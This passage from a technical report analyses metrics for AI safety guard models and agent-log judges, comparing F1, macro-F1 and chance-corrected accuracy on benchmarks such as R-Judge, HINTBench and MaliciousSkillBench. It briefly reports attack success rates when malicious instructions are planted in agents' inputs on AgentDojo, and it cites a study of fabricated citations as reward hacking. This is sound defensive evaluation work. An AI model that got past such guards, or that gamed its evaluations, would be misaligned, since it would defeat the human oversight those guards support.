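| Mistral-Nemo | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest specificity of all the models and wrongly flagged about 8 of the 270 safe logs. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged about 259, yet the two models' F1 scores are almost the same. By the condition above, o3-mini needed a recall of about 0.54 to beat always answering "unsafe", and its recall was barely high enough.

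Wang and colleagues say that all five models with a lower F1 than the rule that always answers "unsafe" distinguish safe logs from unsafe ones. This seems too strong for Claude-3-Haiku, which the published rates place among the five. It flagged about 62% of the unsafe logs and 60% of the safe ones, and its balanced accuracy of 0.51 is within one standard error of chance (computed here). The claim holds up for Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4.1-nano, which separate the two kinds of log better than Llama-3.1-8B does but have a much lower F1.

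The choice of metric also changes what R-Judge seems to measure. Wang and colleagues used rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders, to compare how 20 models rank on R-Judge with how they rank on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Measure on R-Judge | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
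| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

A reader could conclude from F1 that R-Judge mostly measures general ability, and draw the opposite conclusion from specificity. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to recall, which is included in both F1 and balanced accuracy. That is probably only part of the reason, since recall alone correlates much less with general ability. Recall or specificity alone depends heavily on how readily the model flags logs as unsafe, while the two together depend more on whether it can tell safe logs from unsafe ones.

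These correlations are less certain than the score of the rule that always answers "unsafe". The team ran each model once. It wrote down its analysis plans, but without independent timestamps, and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so it calls the whole analysis exploratory. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 for the first nine models and fell to 0.16 with 20 models. The correlations for F1 and specificity still differed when the team left out any one company's models, staying between +0.72 and +0.82 for F1 and between +0.04 and +0.32 for specificity.

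The F1 of 0.690 for the rule that always answers "unsafe" is calculated without running a model. The standard errors of the models' F1 scores were at most 0.03, so o3-mini's lead of 0.012 over the rule could be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a score 0.12 or more below it.

Newer general-purpose models easily beat the rule that always answers "unsafe". *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.924 on R-Judge for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Guard models built to screen chat messages do worse than the rule. In the same test, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.105 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.157.

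### Working back from F1 to the prevalence

StepGuard is a guard model that checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. To show that guards err in different directions, Zheng and colleagues published F1 for four other models together with the share of safe and unsafe items that each got right. They did not give the prevalence alongside, but these three numbers determine it. Solving the formula for π gives

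π = F1 × FPR / [2 × recall − F1 × (1 + recall − FPR)]

ShieldAgent, a guard for agents, has an F1 of 0.629, a recall of 0.964 and a false-positive rate of 0.577. These scores imply that the prevalence of unsafe examples is 0.363/1.056, or 34.4%. The same calculation gives 34.7% for AgentDoG and 34.4% for TS-Guard, two other guards. It gives 37.6% for the general model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but rounding can shift that estimate by several points, and the model's scores are also consistent with 34.5%. At that prevalence, always answering "unsafe" has an F1 of 0.51.

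The last two columns below show the effect of changing the positive class from unsafe to safe. The values for J, the constant rules and F1 on the safe class were computed for this report.

| Model | Safe items right | Unsafe items right | Youden's J | F1, unsafe class | F1, safe class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 94.4% | 74.7% | 0.69 | 0.806 | 0.91 |
| ShieldAgent | 42.3% | 96.4% | 0.39 | 0.629 | 0.59 |
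| AgentDoG | 26.5% | 98.8% | 0.25 | 0.586 | 0.42 |
| Always "unsafe" | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 98.9% | 22.2% | 0.21 | 0.358 | 0.82 |
| Always "safe" | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

On the same answers to the same items, Qwen3-4B-Instruct has the lowest F1 of the four on the unsafe class, below the rule that always answers "unsafe", and the second highest on the safe class. ShieldAgent and AgentDoG each beat the corresponding constant rule on one class and lose to it on the other. AgentDoG and Qwen3-4B-Instruct are about equally good at telling the classes apart, with J values of 0.25 and 0.21. Their F1 scores on the unsafe class differ by 0.23 mainly because AgentDoG flags nearly everything and Qwen3-4B-Instruct flags very little.

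The figures for Qwen3-4B-Instruct are useful as a worked example but are weak evidence about the model itself. In the same paper's main comparison, what appears to be the same model has F1 scores of 0.726 and 0.659 on two sets of agent actions, so the 0.358 may come from a different prompt or version. Its results when guarding a running agent also fit the higher scores better. When Zheng and colleagues put guards in front of an agent on AgentDojo, a test environment with planted malicious instructions, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time without a guard, 18.1% with ShieldAgent and 12.3% with Qwen3-4B.

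### Thresholds that maximise F1

A team choosing a classifier's threshold will often pick the one with the best F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that if the scores are calibrated, this threshold is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach.

F1 is twice the number of unsafe items flagged, divided by the sum of the number of items flagged and the number that are truly unsafe. Flagging one more item, with a probability s of being unsafe, adds 2s to the numerator on average and exactly 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2s is greater than the current F1, so it is worth flagging items until s drops to F1/2.

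F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold that maximises F1 is never above 0.5, the threshold that maximises accuracy. Tuning for F1 therefore flags at least as many items as tuning for accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 50 of them unsafe, a threshold of 0.5 flagged nothing. Flagging the 140 prompts that scored 0.32 gives an F1 of 90/190, or 0.474. Half of that is 0.237, which is below 0.32, so those prompts are still flagged at the F1 threshold.

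An uninformative classifier with calibrated scores gives every item the score π, the prevalence of the unsafe class. It maximises F1 by flagging everything, which gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). The optimal threshold is half the maximum F1, or π/(1 + π), which is below π, so every item passes. Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds at any prevalence above zero. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, such a classifier maximises accuracy by blocking no prompts, but F1 by blocking all of them.

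They found the effect in a system that tagged biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853. When they set each tag's threshold to maximise that tag's F1, the system applied rare tags it could not predict, such as "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. A safety classifier with a separate label for each kind of harm could fail in the same way on its rarest labels.

The threshold also depends on the other items in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. The rule that maximizes F1 flags this item if every other item has a lower probability. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the item is labeled safe.

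Maximizing F1 is an odd way for a safety team to decide what to block, because it makes the weight given to a missed harm depend on the quality of the classifier instead of on the harm. A threshold t is the right choice when a miss is as bad as (1 − t)/t false alarms. If the best F1 is 0.9, the threshold is half that, 0.45, and a miss counts as 1.2 false alarms. If the best F1 is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2 and a miss counts as four.

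Small samples add another problem. Suppose that 5% of items are unsafe and the scores are pure noise. The top-scoring item then has a one-in-twenty chance of being unsafe. If it is, and the tuning set has fewer than about 400 items, flagging only that item gives a higher F1 than flagging everything (computed here, following Lipton and colleagues' argument). Tuning would then set the threshold at the wrong extreme, where almost nothing is flagged.

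A comparison from StepGuard's training shows how F1 can favour a guard that flags more. After the first training stage, the guard was right on 69.3% of safe items and 91.1% of unsafe ones, averaged over several benchmarks. A version with more safe examples in its further training was right on 84.5% of safe items and 76.2% of unsafe ones. The second version has higher accuracy (81.4% against 79.7%) but lower F1 (0.801 against 0.810). The differences are small, and which guard is better depends on how much harm a wrongly blocked action does.

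### When the case for F1 holds

F1 comes from information retrieval, where true negatives are uninteresting because nobody judges a search engine by the millions of irrelevant pages it did not return. The same reasoning applies to safety when harm is rare, because F1, unlike accuracy, then depends mainly on how much harm the classifier finds and what share of its flags are right. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made with NVIDIA, uses average F1 as its headline metric because a model has to catch unsafe content without too many false positives.

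How much F1 penalises false positives depends on the prevalence of unsafe examples. The table, calculated for this report, shows the F1 of a classifier with 90% recall as its false-positive rate rises.

| False-positive rate | 5% unsafe | 50% unsafe | 75% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

At 5% prevalence, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10% nearly halves F1. At 75% prevalence, the same increase lowers F1 by less than 0.02, and a guard that blocks half of all safe items still scores 0.87. The argument for F1 therefore works when "unsafe" is the rare label. On the Taiwanese prompts, a fifth of which were unsafe, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.676, about twice the 0.333 (computed here) for always answering "unsafe".

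Even when unsafe prompts are rare, F1 can favor the wrong classifier if missed harm is much worse than a false alarm. Among the 1,000 prompts, a classifier that finds only 18 of the 50 unsafe ones and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 0.529, while one that finds 45 and raises 95 false alarms has an F1 of 0.474. A children's service would probably want the second. Artificial Analysis advises high-stakes users to look at recall on their own kinds of harm rather than at aggregate F1, and it reports recall and specificity separately.

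Averaging F1 over datasets is also awkward because the always-unsafe rule scores differently on each. The three datasets in that comparison include ToxicChat, where about 7% of examples are toxic, and XSTest, where 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe. The rule scores 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on XSTest, so an F1 of 0.55 is respectable on the first but worse than always answering "unsafe" on the second.

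Benchmarks for agent guards tend to fall outside the range where F1 works well. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that selects a safety policy before judging an agent's log, and compares it with 19 other systems by F1 on the unsafe class. Unsafe logs make up at least half of each of its six test sets. Its version of R-Judge has 1,242 records instead of 571 and a different share of unsafe records, which changes the F1 of the rule that always answers "unsafe". The always-unsafe column was calculated for this report.

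| Test set | Unsafe | Always "unsafe" | RePolicy | Best of the 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 50.0% | 0.667 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| ASSEBench | 54.6% | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| R-Judge | 56.5% | 0.722 | 0.822 | 0.908 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 65.4% | 0.791 | 0.628 | 0.628 |
| HINTBench | 82.2% | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| AgentHazard | 100% | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Mean | | 0.798 | 0.882 | 0.882 |

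The constant rule's mean of 0.798 is higher than 16 of the 19 comparison systems' means, including those of every specialised guard among them. RePolicy, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 score higher than the rule. AgentHazard contains no safe logs, so it cannot measure false alarms, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

On OpenAgentSafety, all 20 systems have a lower F1 than the rule that always answers "unsafe". RePolicy scores 0.628 there. A guard that flags 46% of the unsafe logs and no safe ones would score about the same, as would a rule that flags 60% of all logs at random (both computed here). RePolicy's results on the other mixed sets make random flagging unlikely, but ruling it out would require its recall and specificity on OpenAgentSafety.

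## Macro-F1, its two definitions and its trivial score

F1 on the unsafe class ignores the safe items that a classifier rightly leaves alone, and its value changes if "safe" becomes the positive label. Macro-F1 removes the choice of positive label. It treats each class in turn as the positive one, calculates F1 for it, and takes the plain average. With K classes,

macro-F1 = (F1 of class 1 + F1 of class 2 + … + F1 of class K) / K

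In the invented set of 100 prompts, the classifier's F1 is 0.593 on the unsafe class and 162/173 = 0.936 on the safe class, so its macro-F1 is 0.765. Always answering "safe" is 90% accurate, one percentage point better than the classifier, but its macro-F1 is only 0.474 because its F1 on the unsafe class is zero.

### Micro-F1 and weighted F1

Micro-F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and calculates one F1 from the totals. If every item has exactly one label, each error is a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the true class. With C correct answers and E errors, micro-F1 is 2C/(2C + E + E) = C/(C + E), which is accuracy, so a paper that reports both reports the same number twice. The two differ when an item can have several labels, such as several kinds of harm, or when researchers leave a class like "safe" out of the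 sums.

Weighted F1 averages the class F1 scores, weighting each by the number of items in its class. It is 0.902 on the invented set, close to the accuracy of 0.89. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy and showed that an extra error can raise it. For example, a rule that labels 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts all as "safe" has a weighted F1 of 0.3333. Adding a safe prompt that the rule wrongly flags raises the score to 0.3344 (computed here), because the safe class now has more weight.

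### Classes that the classifier never predicts

If a classifier never predicts a label, its precision for that class is 0/0, and the usual convention sets both the precision and the F1 to zero. As Lipton and colleagues note, the count formula 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) is defined even without true positives, and it equals zero as long as the test set has an item of the class. If software left the class out of the average instead, the always-safe rule's macro-F1 on the invented set would rise from 0.474 to 0.947.

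Under the zero convention, each unused label lowers the highest possible macro-F1 by 1/K. The judge Mistral Small never answered "partial" in Reynolds's experiment, so its macro-F1 on the three task-success labels cannot exceed 0.667.

If a class is missing from both the test set and the guard's predictions, even the count formula gives 0/0 for that class's F1. AgentHazard, one of the sets used to test RePolicy, has only unsafe logs. A guard that flags all of them makes no mistakes, yet its macro-F1 is 0.5 if the safe class's F1 is set to zero and 1 if the average leaves that class out.

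### Two formulas with the same name

Some researchers instead calculate macro-F1 by averaging precision and recall separately over all classes, then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, called this formula the "F1 of averages" and found both it and the mean of the class F1 scores in published work. They proved that the F1 of averages is never lower than the mean of the class F1 scores and can be almost 0.5 higher.

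The two formulas differ most when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse. With two labels, this happens when a guard flags far too much or far too little. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, with safety labels attached, a guard flags all 100 unsafe prompts and 10,000 of the 10,100 safe ones. Its F1 is 0.0196 on each class, so the mean of the F1 scores is also 0.0196. But its average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so the F1 of averages is 0.505. Always answering "safe" scores 0.498 under either formula (computed here), which is far above the guard's mean F1 but slightly below its F1 of averages.

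The formulas can also rank real systems differently. The table compares two of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested on the synthetic part of HINTBench. The last column and ShieldAgent's rates are this report's calculations from the published scores.

| System | Safe logs right | Unsafe logs right | Mean of class F1 scores | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 25.7% | 80.5% | 0.532 | 0.533 |
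| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 33.0% | 0.498 | 0.663 |

Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the class F1 scores because they think the F1 of averages scores classifiers with lopsided errors too high. In this comparison, however, the F1 of averages ranks Qwen3-32B above ShieldAgent, and Qwen3-32B is better at separating unsafe logs from safe ones. Qwen3-32B misses most unsafe logs but flags only one of the 136 safe ones, while ShieldAgent hardly distinguishes the two, flagging 80.5% of the unsafe logs and 74.3% of the safe ones.

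The two definitions often give similar scores. Opitz rescored a 2017 contest on classifying the sentiment of tweets. One of the two official winners scored 0.654 under the mean of class F1 scores and 0.668 under the F1 of averages, while the fifth-place system scored 0.660 and 0.661. The choice of formula reverses their order, but the gap is less than 0.01 either way. Not knowing which formula applies can still put a team at a disadvantage. One entrant in a 2023 contest reported that it had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers used the F1 of averages.

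From here on, macro-F1 means the mean of the class F1 scores.

### The best score without reading the input

Suppose a rule ignores the input and gives class i with probability zᵢ, and a share pᵢ of the items belongs to that class. On a large test set its precision for the class is pᵢ and its recall is zᵢ, so

F1 of class i = 2pᵢzᵢ / (pᵢ + zᵢ)

If the most common class has a share p, the majority baseline's F1 is 2p/(1 + p) on that class and zero on the others, which makes its macro-F1

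2p / [K(1 + p)]

If a classifier guesses each class in proportion to its frequency, then zᵢ = pᵢ and the F1 of each class is pᵢ. These shares add up to 1, so their average, the macro-F1, is 1/K whatever the shares are.

Opitz proves that no rule of this kind can do better than 1/K. The bound follows because the class F1 above is the harmonic mean of pᵢ and zᵢ, which never exceeds their ordinary mean, (pᵢ + zᵢ)/2. These ordinary means add up to 1 over all classes, so the class F1 scores add up to at most 1, and their average is at most 1/K. A single run of random guesses on a small test set can still score above 1/K by luck.

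| Rule | Judge-validation set (8.3% unsafe) | HINTBench, synthetic part (74.6%) | MaliciousSkillBench (77.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.478 | 0.427 | 0.435 |
| The other label every time | 0.077 | 0.202 | 0.187 |
| Fair coin | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| Proportional guessing | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

These macro-F1 scores, computed here, rank the rules differently than accuracy does. On the judge-validation set, always answering "safe" has higher accuracy than proportional guessing but lower macro-F1. With two classes, even a fair coin beats the majority baseline on macro-F1 unless the larger class holds more than about 81% of the items (computed here).

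The majority baseline is therefore too easy to beat on macro-F1, as the five-feature model on MaliciousSkillBench showed. Proportional guessing still scores higher than the majority baseline when there are more classes. With four classes, the largest holding 70% of the items, the majority baseline scores 0.206 and proportional guessing scores 0.25.

The F1 of averages has a slightly different floor, with any input-blind rule that predicts each label at least occasionally scoring 1/K. Opitz states this for all random rules, but his derivation divides by zᵢ, so it does not cover a constant rule. A constant rule scores 2p/[K(1 + p)] under the zero convention.

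### Why macro-F1 still depends on prevalence

Macro-F1 weights each class's F1 equally, but F1 includes precision, which depends on how many items the other classes have. The table shows results computed here for a classifier that always labels 90% of unsafe items and 90% of safe items correctly.

| Prevalence of "unsafe" | F1, unsafe class | F1, safe class | Macro-F1 | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
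| 1% | 0.153 | 0.947 | 0.550 | 0.497 |
| 5% | 0.474 | 0.945 | 0.709 | 0.487 |
| 20% | 0.783 | 0.935 | 0.859 | 0.444 |
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.333 |

The classifier's error rates are the same in every row, yet its macro-F1 ranges from 0.55 to 0.90. As unsafe items become rare, its score falls and the majority baseline's rises, so the classifier's lead shrinks from 0.57 to 0.05. Because the two error rates are equal, prevalences of 80%, 95% and 99% would give the same macro-F1 scores as 20%, 5% and 1%.

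Wang and colleagues warn that the label mix affects comparisons of macro-F1 between test sets. They trained their word-based detector for MaliciousSkillBench several times, leaving out a different source each time and testing on it. Its macro-F1 was 0.329 on ATR Skill Security, where 4.4% of skills are malicious, and 0.733 on SkillFortifyBench, where half are. With the same published error rates but half of the ATR skills malicious, its macro-F1 on ATR would have been 0.628 (computed here). About three quarters of the gap between the two sources therefore comes from their label frequencies.

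### The detectors on MaliciousSkillBench

On the full MaliciousSkillBench dataset, labelling every skill malicious gives an F1 of 0.870 on the malicious class but a macro-F1 of only 0.435 (computed here). Wang and colleagues give this gap as their reason for making macro-F1 the main measure, and their appendix reports the same two scores on the random fifth of the data they used for testing.

They tested the word-based detector, their best, on a random split, on a split that kept malicious skills with similar templates on the same side, and on three sources absent from its training data.

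| Test | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | F1, malicious | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 53 of 1,501 | 42 of 447 | 0.968 | 0.895 | 0.932 |
| Similar templates kept together | 81 of 1,501 | 39 of 447 | 0.959 | 0.872 | 0.916 |
| Unseen sources | 37 of 839 | 340 of 545 | 0.810 | 0.521 | 0.665 |
| Always "malicious", unseen sources | 0 of 839 | 545 of 545 | 0.755 | 0 | 0.377 |

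On the unseen sources, the detector still finds 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flags 62.4% of the harmless ones. Its F1 on the malicious class is still 0.810, but flagging everything would score 0.755. Macro-F1 shows the failure much more clearly.

The change in prevalence does not explain this fall. The malicious share is 77.1% in the random test and 60.6% in the unseen sources. If the detector kept its error rates from the random test, its macro-F1 at the lower share would be 0.938 (computed here), slightly higher than in the random test. The false alarms, however, come from a narrow range of harmless skills: ATR supplies 455 of the 545, SkillFortifyBench the other 90, and the third source none.

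Wang and colleagues also ran three existing security scanners on the unseen sources and trained a simple classifier on sentence representations from MiniLM, a small language model.

| Detector | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based detector | 95.6% | 62.4% | 0.665 |
| MiniLM classifier | 89.5% | 74.9% | 0.554 |
| Proportional guessing | 60.6% | 60.6% | 0.500 |
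| Always "malicious" | 100% | 100% | 0.377 |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 0.349 |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.308 |
| Always "harmless" | 0% | 0% | 0.283 |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% | 0.281 |

All three scanners score below the always-malicious rule, and SkillSpector also scores just below the always-harmless rule because its only three flags were wrong. SkillFortify flagged harmless skills twice as often as malicious ones, yet its macro-F1 is higher than that of Cisco's scanner. Swapping SkillFortify's two labels would raise its macro-F1 to 0.625 (computed here). Cisco's scanner flagged very few skills, but 21 of its 27 flags were right (computed here from the published rates). Macro-F1 penalises it heavily for missing nearly all the malicious skills. That is reasonable for a scanner meant to find them, but the score does not show that its few flags are informative.

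These results are weak evidence of how the scanners perform in general, because Wang and colleagues gave them only each skill's main instruction file and ran SkillSpector with its language model switched off.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the uneven classes caused the poor results on unseen sources. They removed malicious skills until both classes were the same size in training and testing, then retrained the detectors. Macro-F1 rose from 0.665 to 0.710 for the word-based detector but fell from 0.661 to 0.633 for a second word-based model, which used logistic regression.

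But the proportion of malicious skills in the test had changed too. With its original error rates, the logistic regression model would have scored 0.633 (computed here) on a test where half the skills were malicious. It scored the same after retraining, so its apparent loss comes from the new proportion. The better detector would have scored 0.635 on that test with its original error rates, so retraining improved its score by about 0.075, not 0.045. After retraining, it flagged 43.3% of the harmless skills instead of 62.4%, but found about 87% (computed here) of the malicious ones instead of 95.6%.

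### Rescoring HINTBench with equal classes

HINTBench's main results use 400 unsafe and 136 safe logs. To find out how much this imbalance mattered, Wang and colleagues kept all the safe logs, drew 136 of the unsafe ones at random, and rescored the models' existing answers, averaging the results over five draws. Because the answers stayed the same, any change in the scores comes from the label mix, apart from some sampling noise.

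The table shows some of the 19 systems. The rates for the three guard models were computed here from their published scores.

| System | Safe logs right | Unsafe logs right | Macro-F1, full set | Macro-F1, equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.7% | 87.5% | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 84.6% | 83.0% | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| GLM-5 | 86.0% | 78.8% | 0.775 | 0.826 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 89.7% | 72.3% | 0.742 | 0.816 |
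| GPT-5.5 | 59.6% | 85.5% | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| ShieldAgent | 25.7% | 80.5% | 0.532 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 33.0% | 0.498 | 0.624 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 7.4% | 95.8% | 0.483 | 0.400 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.2% | 10.5% | 0.293 | 0.415 |

Balancing mostly helped systems that flag few logs as unsafe. In the full set, MiniMax-M2.5 correctly passed 122 safe logs but also passed 111 unsafe ones, so only 52% of its "safe" answers were right. The balanced set has a third as many unsafe logs, so the model would pass about 38 of them, and about 76% of its "safe" answers would be right (computed here). Its lead over GPT-5.5 grows from less than two points to nine.

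Wang and colleagues conclude that the rankings remain largely consistent. This is fair for the 13 general-purpose models, whose two rankings have a correlation of 0.95 (computed here), although GLM-5 overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6 by a margin too small to matter. The conclusion is less true once the guard models are included. On the full set, ShieldAgent scores above all three smaller Qwen3 models they tested, but it falls below them with equal classes. Llama Guard 3 trails AgentDoG-Qwen-7B by 19 points on the full set and leads it by 1.5 points with equal classes.

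The rescoring also changes which systems appear to beat guessing. Qwen3-32B's macro-F1 is just below the 0.5 of proportional guessing on the full set and well above it with equal classes. The model flags a third of the unsafe logs and almost none of the safe ones, so it can tell them apart to some extent, even though its full-set score is no better than guessing.

For the strong models, the F1 scores on the two classes also move closer together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes from 0.713 on safe logs and 0.894 on unsafe ones to 0.810 and 0.833. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models' good results do not come merely from a bias towards answering "unsafe". The conclusion is right, but much of the narrowing follows from making the classes equal in size. The share of each class that a model classifies correctly is more direct evidence, and it was available without rescoring.

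### "The classes are imbalanced, so we use macro-F1"

Researchers often justify macro-F1 by saying that their classes are uneven. Opitz collected examples, including "due to the imbalanced dataset" and the claim that macro-averaging gives all labels equal weight. He also examined 42 overview papers from five years of SemEval, an annual series of contests in language processing. Macro-F1 was the most common metric. Only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for their metric. By his judgement, about a tenth gave a sensible argument for their metric and 14.3% gave a weak one like those above, while 73.8% gave none or merely called the metric standard. The papers are not about safety classifiers, but the missing formulas matter for any field that uses two versions of macro-F1.

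Class imbalance is a sound objection to accuracy, or to F1 on the common class. Wang and colleagues make this argument properly for MaliciousSkillBench, because they name the rule that would exploit the measure they reject and report its score. But imbalance alone doesn't justify choosing macro-F1 in particular, since other measures also give constant rules a low score.

Macro-F1 also does not treat the classes equally in a strict sense. Opitz tests metrics for five properties, and macro-F1 has all but one of them, since its value can change when only the class frequencies change. Lipton and colleagues add that macro-F1 can effectively give rare labels more than equal weight. Even an uninformed rule gets a high F1 on a common label, so scores there have little room to vary. On MaliciousSkillBench, a detector can gain only 0.13 in F1 over the always-malicious rule on the malicious class, but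 it can gain 0.63 over the always-harmless rule on the harmless class, where that rule has an F1 of 0.373. When the word-based detector was tested on unseen sources instead of the random split, the harmless class accounted for 70% of its fall in macro-F1 (computed here).

Macro-F1 gives extra weight to the rare class, which may be what a team wants if that class is "unsafe". In MaliciousSkillBench and HINTBench, the rare class is the harmless one, so macro-F1 gives the extra weight to harmless items. Whether that is appropriate depends on how bad each kind of error is, which a team can't determine from class imbalance alone.

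Opitz advises researchers to state the formula, to consider how the class frequencies in their data compare with those they expect in use, and to report the recall of every class if there are only a few classes. With two classes, readers can calculate macro-F1 at any prevalence from the two recalls. They can't recover the recalls from macro-F1, even if they know the prevalence.

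## What "prior-corrected accuracy" can mean

The recalls of the two classes can also be used to correct accuracy for label frequency, but "prior-corrected accuracy" has no settled formula. The survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) describes both Cohen's κ and the Matthews correlation coefficient as "chance-corrected". Opitz shows that accuracy would equal the unweighted average of the class recalls if every class had the same prevalence. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) defines a "prior-adjusted maximum accuracy" that differs from all of these.

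Most of the formulas subtract the score of a reference rule, give every class equal weight, or recalculate accuracy for a stated prevalence. The choice of formula can change the sign of the result. On safety risk, Reynolds's judge matched 39 of 54 labels and the majority baseline matched 43. The judge scores −0.36 when measured from the majority baseline (computed here), but its κ is +0.14.

### Subtracting a reference score

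If the most common label has a share p of the items, then

excess over majority = (accuracy − p) / (1 − p)

This is 0 for the majority baseline, 1 for a perfect classifier and negative for anything less accurate than the baseline. The invented set of 100 prompts had 8 true positives, 2 false negatives, 9 false positives and 81 true negatives, so the classifier's excess is (0.89 − 0.90)/0.10 = −0.10. When "safe" is the more common label, the formula is the same as

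excess over majority = recall − FPR × (1 − π)/π

At a prevalence of 10%, one extra point of false-positive rate therefore cancels nine points of recall.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic verifier and a language-model judge to decide whether citations were real or fabricated. In a first hand-check the pipeline was right 96% of the time, but 88% of the citations were real, so always answering "real" scored 88%. The excess over majority is 0.67 (computed here), but the pipeline's lead was only four citations on a set with six fabrications, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). A second check used 150 citations, with more fabrications, and weighted the results by the sampling design. Accuracy was 71.9% against 54.6% for the baseline. The excess was only 0.38 (computed here), yet the evidence that the pipeline beats the baseline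 was far stronger (p = 0.00006).

Cohen's κ has the same form with a different reference. If the classifier labels a share f of all items unsafe, an independent labeller with that same habit would agree with the true labels at a rate of

e = πf + (1 − π)(1 − f)

and κ = (accuracy − e)/(1 − e). In the invented set f is 17%, so e is 0.1 × 0.17 + 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.764 and κ is 0.126/0.236 = 0.534. The excess over majority was negative because always answering "safe" is right 90% of the time. Someone who flags 17% of prompts at random is right only 76.4% of the time, which is a much easier reference to beat.

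### Giving the classes equal weight

Balanced accuracy and Youden's J both weight recall and specificity equally. On the invented set, balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85 and J is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.70. Because J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, the two always rank classifiers in the same order. Collot and colleagues list other names for J, including informedness, bookmaker informedness and net detection rate.

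The bookmaker in the name comes from a betting interpretation, which Opitz works through. The classifier stakes one coin on each answer, and a correct answer pays fair odds of one divided by the frequency of the true label. In the invented set, a correct "unsafe" pays 10 coins and a correct "safe" pays 1.11. The classifier collects 8 × 10 + 81 × 1.11 = 170 coins for a stake of 100, a profit of 70 coins, or 0.7 per bet, which equals J. Always answering "safe" collects 90 × 1.11 = 100 coins and always answering "unsafe" collects 10 × 10 = 100, so both break even, as does, on average, any strategy that uses only the label frequencies.

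### Recalculating for a stated prevalence

The label frequencies that weight recall and specificity in the accuracy formula need not be the test set's own. For any stated prevalence π′,

accuracy at π′ = π′ × recall + (1 − π′) × specificity

The invented classifier scores 0.898 at a prevalence of 2%, 0.88 at 20% and 0.85 at 50%, where the formula is balanced accuracy.

These figures should be compared with the accuracy of the better constant rule at the same prevalence, which is the larger of π′ and 1 − π′. At 2% prevalence, the classifier's 0.898 is well below the 0.98 from always answering "safe", but at 20% its 0.88 is above the baseline of 0.80. The classifier is more accurate than both constant rules at prevalences between 11.1% and 81.8% (computed here).

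The formula leaves the classifier's labels unchanged. The prior-adjusted maximum accuracy of Flores and colleagues uses Bayes' rule to correct the scores for the new prevalence and then relabels the items, so it estimates what the classifier could achieve after adjustment. Suppose the invented classifier gave calibrated scores of 8/17 = 0.47 to each prompt it flagged and 2/83 = 0.024 to the others. At a prevalence of 2%, the higher score falls to 0.14. A threshold of 0.5 then labels every prompt safe, and the accuracy is 0.98 instead of 0.898 (computed here). Without further explanation, "accuracy adjusted to 2% prevalence" could refer to either number.

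### Two relatives

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the classifier's labels, with both coded as 0 and 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC is 630/1,127 = 0.559 on the invented set. Its absolute value is the geometric mean of J and J's counterpart for the classifier's answers, which is the precision of "unsafe" plus the precision of "safe" minus one. MCC therefore falls when most flags are wrong, even if J stays the same.

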